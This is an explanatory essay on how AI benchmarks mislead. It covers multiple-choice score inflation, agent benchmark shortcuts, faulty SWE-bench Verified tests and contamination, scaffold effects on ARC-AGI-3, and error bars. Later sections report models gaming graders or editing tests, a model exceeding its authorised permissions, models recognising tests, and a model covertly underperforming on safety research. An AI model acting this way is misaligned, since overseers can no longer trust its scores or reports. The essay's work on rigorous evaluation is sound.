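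In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with a format that makes it harder to eliminate wrong options but still shows the right answers. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. With five questions of four options each, a model has to match each question to one of 20 options, and the wrong options for each question include the correct answers to the other four.

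On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Strong models apparently recognise most answers without needing to eliminate the alternatives. This is compatible with the large gaps Ran and colleagues found, because recognising a number in a list is much easier than calculating it.

Eltahir and colleagues also removed the right answer from two of every five questions and told the models that they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining answers for 17% of these questions, and seven of the eight open-weight models (those that anyone can download) did so for 87% to 100% of them. The researchers had turned off reasoning or set it as low as possible, so the models might do better in normal use. But an ordinary multiple-choice test could not have revealed the problem,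 because it always includes a right answer. In real work, the right answer may not be among the listed options, as when a technician's checklist omits the cause of a machine's fault.

### Changing the order and the wording

A model that can answer a question should choose the correct option wherever it appears. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared in every position, and counted the questions on which a model did not choose the same answer every time.

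| Model | Accuracy in the original order | Questions on which its answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 55% |

When the options were reordered, Llama's answers stayed the same on only 45% of the questions, yet it got 59% right in the original order. So on at least 14% of the questions, it got the point for an answer that changed when the options moved, which accuracy alone doesn't show. When GPT-4.1 mini had to write an answer before a second step matched it to an option, its answers became more stable, with no significant change in accuracy.

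Leading models are less sensitive to the order of the answer options, but it can still affect their scores. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes runs with shuffled options. On M-ARC, a small test, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points across shuffled runs but by only two when the order stayed fixed, so randomness in the model's answers explains little of the variation. Scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by about five points with shuffling, and by three and two points respectively without it.

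Rewording had less effect, at least on calculations. Ran and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of 436 new problems and also changed the numbers in most of them. Neither change significantly affected any model's accuracy, and the models' ranking barely changed. The models had to calculate these answers rather than choose them, so the result does not show that multiple-choice questions are equally robust.

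### Defining a concept and using it

Free-text questions can create an illusion too. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "illusion of understanding" potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

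They start from why exams work for people. They treat each way of understanding a concept as a rule, *f*, that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and write *f*\* for the correct rule. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which *f*\* is the only rule a person might hold that gives all the correct answers. Keystones are possible because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to detect the mistake.

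A model might follow rules that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. We have only an illusion of understanding the model if we interpret its right answers as we would a person's without checking that its mistakes follow the same patterns as people's mistakes.

To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when recognising examples. The researchers reported this as 55% because they doubled the error rate, so that 100% would mean no better than a coin toss.

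A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study did not give people the same tasks. This is a good objection to the claim that no human would make such mistakes, but a weaker one to the practical point that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. The post also halves all three failure rates, but the paper's table shows that only the rate for recognising examples was doubled.

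The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are mixed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of whether models can reason about what other people know. On one test, a Llama model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this to behaviour and judgements. On a second test the gaps were under nine points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at understanding. Changing the prompts narrowed the gap, so the models did not entirely lack the ability.

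Ran and colleagues likewise found that some models stated the right formula but then failed to apply it consistently over a long calculation. Stronger reasoning models made this mistake less often, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% on their new problems. The fault is therefore not inherent to language models, but evaluators still have to test for it in the model and subject they care about.

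### When multiple choice is good enough

Multiple choice often works for comparing models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives six chatbots 150 questions about the news, with and without answer options. Their overall accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without, but the comparisons between chatbots still held. A buyer can use inflated scores to choose the better of two products if the inflation is similar for both, but not to learn how often either product will be right.

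Multiple choice inflates some models' scores more than others. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options, the models' new rankings correlated strongly with the old ones on text benchmarks (0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order), but less strongly on images and video (0.65 to 0.82). Models with similar scores were the most likely to change places. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in ordinary multiple choice but trailed it by about two points with pooled options.

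Multiple-choice scores also depend on when the model sees the options. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice was a good proxy for free-text performance if the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view did significantly better than in free text. Replacing some options with "none of the above" reduced this advantage, but making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce it. Evaluators cannot stop a reasoning model from reasoning again once the options appear, so they cannot use the more reliable version of the format with many leading models.

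Sometimes the real job is to choose from a list, as when a clerk assigns each complaint to one of five departments. A multiple-choice test suits this kind of job if it offers the same options the clerk would have.

Grading free-text responses by answer matching works only if a question has a single correct answer and is clear without its options. It does not suit translation, summaries or most programming, where many different answers can be right. Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of the questions in their two benchmarks to meet these requirements, which left a larger proportion of science and mathematics questions. They found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options.

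The grader can also be wrong. Models that grade without a reference answer tend to mark too many answers correct. Accepting wrong answers accounted for more than 80% of the errors Chandak and colleagues found when leading models graded this way. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from a matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when another model grades it.

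## Testing agents without rewarding shortcuts

Agents can score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. They are rarely given a list of answers to choose from, so they usually cannot spot the right one by its wording. But they can keep trying until something works, follow rules that their developers wrote for that particular test, or hand in work that satisfies the grader but is otherwise useless.

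Kapoor and colleagues described many of these problems in their 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*. The models they tested are long out of date, but evaluators still have to deal with most of the problems they found.

### Counting the cost

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Nearly all come with a few example tests, which an agent can run on its program before submitting it. The program counts as correct if it passes a further set of tests.

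By 2024 several agents had high scores on HumanEval, and many researchers attributed the scores to elaborate methods. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of these agents and compared them with much simpler methods. LDB debugs failed programs, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes down why an attempt failed before it tries again. One of the simpler methods, "Retry", prompts GPT-4 for a new program whenever the last one fails an example test, up to five times. Another, "Warming", does the same but makes the model's output more random on later attempts.

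| Method, using GPT-4 | Average accuracy over five runs | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no agent | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming and the best of the complex agents did not differ significantly in accuracy, and LATS cost over 50 times as much as warming. On average, LATS and Reflexion were slightly less accurate than GPT-4 with a single attempt. The results were similar with older versions of the models.

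This does not prove that planning and reflection are useless. GPT-4 alone scored nearly 90%, which left little room for a better agent to show an advantage, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such methods may help on harder programming tasks. They object that nobody could tell whether the methods helped, because the developers had not compared their agents with simple retrying.

Retrying also depends on having a quick way to check the work. If an agent's program fails an example test, the agent knows the program is wrong while there is still time to write another. A shop's agent that refunds the wrong customer may get no such warning, and it cannot undo the refund.

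Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to report cost alongside accuracy, even when the evaluators only care about which design is cleverest. Otherwise, a developer can reach the top of a leaderboard by paying for more attempts. Reporting cost also lets buyers rule out any agent that is both less accurate and more expensive than another.

Developers can also design agents for both accuracy and low cost. Kapoor and colleagues did this on HotPotQA, where a system has to find the Wikipedia passages needed to answer a question. They searched for a prompt that was both short and accurate, and cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions. A leaderboard that ranks agents by accuracy alone gives developers no reason to reduce cost.

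### What developers and buyers need to know

Buyers need to know prices, but prices are of little use to a model developer testing whether a new training method works, because they change from month to month and vary by seller. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a test designed for developers can mislead buyers who rely on it.

NovelQA, for example, tests whether models can handle very long texts by giving them a whole novel and asking all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with retrieval, in which software finds a few relevant passages for each question and the model reads only those. Both methods got about 68% of the questions right. Giving GPT-4 the full novels cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80, so retrieval looked about half as expensive.

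But people who use a chatbot to discuss a novel ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the whole book again for each one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that retrieval would be more than 20 times cheaper than this. NovelQA's developers never said that their test was a guide to running costs, but a company that used the NovelQA leaderboard to choose a product could still end up paying a lot to run it.

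Indirect measures of cost can mislead buyers too. To promote a model, the French company Mistral used a chart that compared models by the number of parameters active at a time. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B should cost about the same to run, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

### What to keep hidden

Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks. If developers can see them all, they can build the answers into the agent. At the extreme, an agent that looks up each answer in a table would score 100%. A rule written into an agent's software works every time, whereas a model may not remember a test item from its training data.

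Evaluators guard against this with a held-out set of items that developers have not seen. Kapoor and colleagues point out that how these items must be new depends on what the agent is supposed to do. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each one held out the kind of items its level requires.

| What the agent should handle | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
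|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of problem that stays the same | US grade-school maths | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task whose circumstances can change | Booking a flight on a website that may be redesigned | Problems that differ from the earlier ones, such as a changed website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Anything people do on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

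Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, and seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. The count of five is generous, because it includes benchmarks whose builders had only said that they intended to create a suitable set. Kapoor and colleagues also had to guess how general many of the benchmarks were meant to be, because their builders had not said.

WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. In 2024 the top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent and more than double the best result in the original WebArena paper. It reached that score with rules that its developers had written for the tasks in the test. For instance, to find a Reddit user's profile, one rule adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address.

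Such a rule breaks as soon as the site changes its addresses. An agent may also need dozens of rules to finish one task, so small risks add up. If a task needs 30 rules and each works 99% of the time, the agent finishes the task only about 74% of the time. The rules would not help at all on an unfamiliar website.

STeP's developers wanted to find out how to combine rules for tasks they knew in advance. WebArena allowed this, so they were not cheating. But it would be a mistake to read the 35.8% score as the agent's chance of completing a task on the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark builders responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one test that resists them is much easier than inspecting every agent.

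ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, keeps some of the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark hidden so that nobody can memorise them. This protects against rules written for particular games, but less so against an agent that is good at this style of game and little else. Detecting such an agent would require keeping a whole domain hidden.

### Results that nobody can repeat

Kapoor and colleagues also had trouble reproducing published results. Many reported accuracies were higher than the best of the team's five runs, and some reported baselines were lower than the worst of the five. Both errors make a new agent look better than it is.

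Part of the trouble was that scores reported for the same benchmark came from different tests. Three HumanEval problems lack the example tests that some agents rely on, though a model that answers once doesn't need them. The Reflexion and LATS developers left out problems without example tests, while LDB's developers wrote the missing tests, and a public leaderboard ranked all the results together. STeP's developers left out eight WebArena tasks. The evaluation code for STeP and LATS also marked some failed tasks as correct.

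The test environment can also distort scores. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so an agent that gets several posting tasks in a row is more likely to fail the later ones. The same agent may therefore get a different score if the tasks are run in a different order.

Repeating a test would reveal many of these problems, but it is expensive. A single run of an agent on SWE-bench, a set of over 2,000 programming tasks, could cost more than $8,000 with a limit of $4 per task. This is probably one reason developers rarely published error bars.

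*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a shared system for running these tests. It reports 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. The system runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours, and it removes many common bugs. Kapoor and Stroebl also publish the complete logs, so other researchers can check how an agent got its points.

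### Leaked items and faulty answer keys

Running a test properly does not help if the test itself is bad. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

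Each problem in the benchmark comes from a real fault or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 public software projects. The model is given the description and the old code, and has to write the change. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and only 500 made it into the new version.

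Two years later, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, usually because the tests rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

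The 59.4% applies to hard problems, so it overstates how common such faults are in the whole benchmark. The faults still affect 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, and faulty tests may explain part of the slowdown.

A model can pass a faulty test if its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The model had evidently learned this from public material about the project.

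OpenAI then checked how much models from three companies remembered. It gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers.

An interviewer that knows the answers might give them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks. The interviews show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Its reasons for dropping the benchmark do not depend on an exact figure. The task descriptions leave out details that the benchmark's tests require, so a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over an equally skilled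 programming model that does not.

Epoch AI, which also runs *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its page. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same check found fewer and milder leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI also recommended tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. These tasks are expensive, but a model cannot have read them on the internet.

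### Graders that accept bad work

A grader can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark builders a checklist for finding such faults. One of its examples is τ-bench, the customer-service test with the water bottle, which can count an empty reply as a success.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that reads the policy and politely explains the refusal passes. An agent that says nothing also passes, unless the task requires certain words in the reply. The test's builder can easily catch this fault by running an agent that does nothing and checking whether it scores above zero.

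An agent that does nothing gets such points by accident, but a capable one may find the weakness itself. If its task is to make a program pass a set of tests, it might edit the tests instead of the program. If another language model grades its work, it might write whatever that model tends to score highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of writing for the grader in this way. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which gives his impression as a user rather than a measurement, describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

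After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

A grader that checks only the answer could give full marks to an agent that broke into the wrong computer to find it. So evaluators also have to check what the agent did. Hard tasks are useful for this because an honest attempt is likely to fail. The result for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own test of one kind of misbehaviour.

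### One model, two scores

Even with hidden items and a sound grader, a score can depend heavily on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to learn what the controls do and how to win by playing. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so a score of 50% does not mean the agent finished half the games.

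ARC Prize tests some models in two set-ups. In the standard one, every model gets the same simple scaffold and selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, a model can use memory features its developer designed. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with those for two later models in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

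| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard set-up, but by only 2.5 points when each uses its own developer's features. The highest standard score in Faisal's report is Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. Comparing that figure with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would not show that Astra is the better player, because the 100% came from a different set-up.

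OpenAI found one reason for such gaps when it investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

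OpenAI switched on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra's best result with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for its best standard result, so the extra points did not come from more computing. On HumanEval, by contrast, the most expensive scaffold added nothing. Memory matters a great deal in a long game that the player has to learn, and much less in a short programming problem, so researchers cannot assume that a finding about scaffolds on one benchmark will hold on another.

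### Which score measures capability

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave the score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model gets 62.7% with the benchmark's own scaffold (or "harness"). But no model can play these games without a scaffold, and someone also had to choose the standard one.

Both figures measure capability, but for different systems, because a system includes its scaffold. Which one to use depends on the decision being made.

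The higher figure is more useful to a company that plans to build a product with OpenAI's memory features, since it comes from a setup close to the one the company would use. OpenAI also recommends such settings for comparing models, because they match real use in its products. If the company's software cannot use these features, the standard figure is the better guide.

Researchers who want to compare models usually prefer the standard set-up, because it gives every model the same help. ARC Prize adds that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. But this help is more useful to some models than to others. OpenAI trains its models to look back at their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes this reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts models that rely on it less. The comparison then partly measures how well each model suits the scaffold.

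According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has suggested, as a compromise, allowing settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all of its customers can use. He admits that results from different companies may then not be strictly comparable, but considers this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

His rule also separates the provider's set-up from STeP's, because a feature that lets a model remember its plans is useful in any long task, while a rule about Reddit addresses is useful only on Reddit. GPT-6 Astra got its 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, so its developers could not have written rules for those particular games.

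Other cases are harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for its own scaffold with Claude Opus 5, which officially scores about 30%. The agent wrote 734 small programs while playing 25 games. Unlike STeP's rules, these programs came from the agent itself, so the method might well work on new games. But ARC Prize has published 25 games for anyone to play, and if these were the same ones, the scaffold's developers could have practised on them. A similar score on hidden games would be more convincing.

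ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, with a scaffold that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with the results of people who had no such tools.

The most useful score for a hospital's security official is usually the one from the best scaffold anyone has tried, because attackers are free to choose that scaffold. A low score from a plain scaffold would be falsely reassuring. Booz Allen's index tested models without scaffolds, so it may understate what an attacker could do with the models.

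These ARC-AGI-3 scores do not measure an AI's chance of success in an ordinary job. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Too little time, and too little help

An agent that runs out of time or money partway through a task usually gets the same zero as one that made no progress. If a task takes 60 steps and the evaluator stops every agent after 50, all of them fail, and the result doesn't measure their ability. Someone using the same agent at work can let it continue.

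A test's budget can greatly affect the score. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI later confirmed that it had released a different version from the one ARC Prize tested, so neither score applied to the model customers could buy.

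However, more reasoning effort does not always help. Kapoor and Stroebl found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their runs. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra also did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the standard scaffold, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider's scaffold, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The gap between the two scaffolds was therefore much larger at the low setting than at the maximum, and an evaluator who tried only one setting would have missed this. To learn what a system can do, evaluators have to test several combinations of budget and scaffold.

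Most tests also leave users out. They either grade a chatbot's first answer to a question or have an agent do a whole task by itself. In practice, a user might point out a mistake, or approve an important email before the agent sends it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success on a set of difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

A test without this help can therefore make a model look useless when it could be a good assistant. But the 86% measures the model and a person working together, and would depend on that person's skill. It is much more relevant to an employer whose programmers will check the model's work than to one who hopes to do without programmers.

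Whether it is worse for a score to be too low or too high depends on how it will be used. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, lists the evaluations it uses to assess "High" or "Critical" capabilities separately from others that it includes for information. If an evaluator gives a model too little time in a test for dangerous abilities, the score may be too low, and the company may release the model with too few safeguards. For a shop testing a refund agent, a score that is too high is the greater risk, so the shop should test the agent with the scaffold, budget and staff it will actually have.

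### When a model recognises a test

A test reveals little about how an AI model usually behaves if the model can detect that it is being tested. Similarly, an officer in a marked car learns little about how people usually drive, because they drive more carefully when they see a police car. A model may recognize a test because the tasks are often unusually neat, with a clear goal and everything needed to reach it, or because a well-known benchmark appeared in its training data.

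For example, while reasoning about the edit_only parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This shows that the model was taking an unseen grader into account. It does not prove that the model would have worked differently for a customer, and a human programmer might also expect somebody to test the code.

Recognizing that it is being tested could raise or lower a model's score. A model that expects hidden tests may concentrate on what they are likely to check and neglect things a customer would care about, such as whether other programmers can understand the code. A model could also do worse on purpose if doing well would have consequences that its training has taught it to avoid.

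Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) discusses evidence that the model deliberately held back on safety research without saying so. This involves holding back on a type of work rather than in response to recognizing a test, but it undermines the same assumption, that a model which does badly could not have done better. More time or a better scaffold would not fix a score that is low because the model held back.

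To check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators can give it the same task twice, once in the usual test format and once disguised as an ordinary request, with the untidy files and irrelevant messages of real work. If the results differ, the second is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in use. If they match, evaluators can be somewhat more confident in the test, although the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

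## Reporting results without hiding where a system fails

Even a well-built test can mislead people if they see only the average result. Burnell and colleagues argue this in a 2023 *Science* article, and their main example is a system that classifies faces as male or female. The system was right 90% of the time overall, but when researchers broke that figure down, they found that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

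Burnell and colleagues add that the same classifier would score much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. Averaging over different tasks makes a score even harder to interpret. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, has a leaderboard based on such an average, so a task about sports counts as much as one about cause and effect.

A system can beat people overall and still make mistakes that they would not. One breast cancer screening system did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital manager who saw only the overall result might replace the radiologists with the system, but a breakdown showing the missed cancers would give the manager a reason to use both.

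Individual results can also show that a system relies on a shortcut. One image classifier was excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied on the backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. Its accuracy did not reveal this because the test pictures contained the same clues.

### One score, three success rates

Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, and a system tries each item ten times. It succeeds in 96% of its attempts at the easy items and 36% of its attempts at the hard ones. Its overall score is:

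0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%

This is a good estimate of its success rate only where one case in ten is hard. The table shows its success rate for other mixes of cases, and compares the system with one that succeeds 88% of the time on both easy and hard cases.

| Setting | Share of hard cases | First system | Steadier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 10% | 90% | 88% |
| A workplace where half the cases are hard | 50% | 66% | 88% |
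| Someone else picks only hard cases | 100% | 36% | 88% |

The steadier system scores two points lower on the benchmark, but it is the better choice wherever more than about 13% of the cases are hard. The last row could describe a fraudster who sends a shop's refund agent only the kinds of request that confuse it. Even 36% may then overestimate the agent's success rate, because it is an average over ten hard items and the fraudster can keep using the hardest one.

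These figures assume that hard cases are about as difficult in the new setting as in the test. Readers can't calculate the figures from the 90% alone. They need the evaluator to publish either the two separate rates or each item's result and whether that item is hard.

### Four guidelines and their costs

Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to explain how they calculate any averages and to break results down by any feature that might affect performance. For a refund agent, this could mean separate success rates for returns, exchanges and requests that the shop's policy forbids. They also ask evaluators to design each benchmark to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label every item with its features. Evaluators should then publish every result they record for every system on every item, including details such as response times, along with the labels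 and other information about the items, so that other researchers can do their own analyses.

The design of the test matters because researchers can break results down by a feature only if it varies enough in the test. Researchers often collect a large dataset and set aside a random part of it as the test. If the dataset contains only a few darker-skinned women, the test will contain even fewer, too few to reliably estimate the system's error rate for them.

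Burnell and colleagues admit that labelling every item is laborious, that detailed results take up space in a paper, and that deciding which features to examine takes time and expertise. Breaking the data into small groups can also produce false findings. If an evaluator checks 20 unrelated features that make no difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using many varied items, choosing the features in advance and adjusting for the number of comparisons. How detailed the breakdown should be depends on the harm a failure could do, so results for a cancer screening system should be broken down further than those for a film recommender.

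### How far off a score could be

A score can be too high or too low just because of which items happened to be in the test. If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. If researchers repeatedly drew new items and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the system's true success rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With the same score on 1,000 items, the interval would extend just under two points either way.

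*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score. Leaderboards typically still rank models without any estimate of uncertainty, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector.

The uncertainty is much larger for a small group of items, such as the ten hard ones in the example above. Suppose the system's success rates on them are 100%, 100%, 80%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average 36%. Treating the 100 attempts as independent results would give an interval of about 27% to 45%. But we learn little about other items from ten attempts at the same one, so Miller calculates the error from the average score on each item. That gives an interval of about 10% to 62%.

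Even this is probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual formula on simulated results with known true success rates. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the formula was less reliable with fewer items. If a system gets ten out of ten, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 72% to 100%.

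On AISI's cyber ranges, Claude Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts at the company network and three of ten at the industrial network. The 95% Wilson intervals for these success rates are about 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, respectively. They apply to further attempts at the same networks, and would be wider for company or industrial networks in general.

Large benchmarks have this problem too when researchers divide them into small groups. FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Readers would learn almost nothing from a success rate for one of these small categories.

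Related items also make a score less certain than it looks. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in French may well get it wrong in Thai, so the 2,500 items provide less information than 2,500 different problems would. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

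Survey statisticians have a formula for how much related items increase the variance, which is the square of the standard error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives it as:

1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of items in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Grouping makes no difference when *ρ* is 0, but when *ρ* is 1 each group counts as a single item, so MGSM would be no more informative than a test of 250 problems. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a *ρ* of about 0.28, which makes its 2,500 items equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

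### These questions or all questions like them

Repeating an evaluation can give a different score because the model answers the same questions differently or because the evaluator uses different questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise, and their variances add up to the total variance. Asking each question more times reduces only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, unlimited attempts at each question would remove only two thirds of the variance.

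Sometimes people care only about how a system does on a fixed set of questions. Wang's examples include a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important unsolved problems. In most other cases, people want to measure the ability behind the score, so they have to allow for both kinds of noise.

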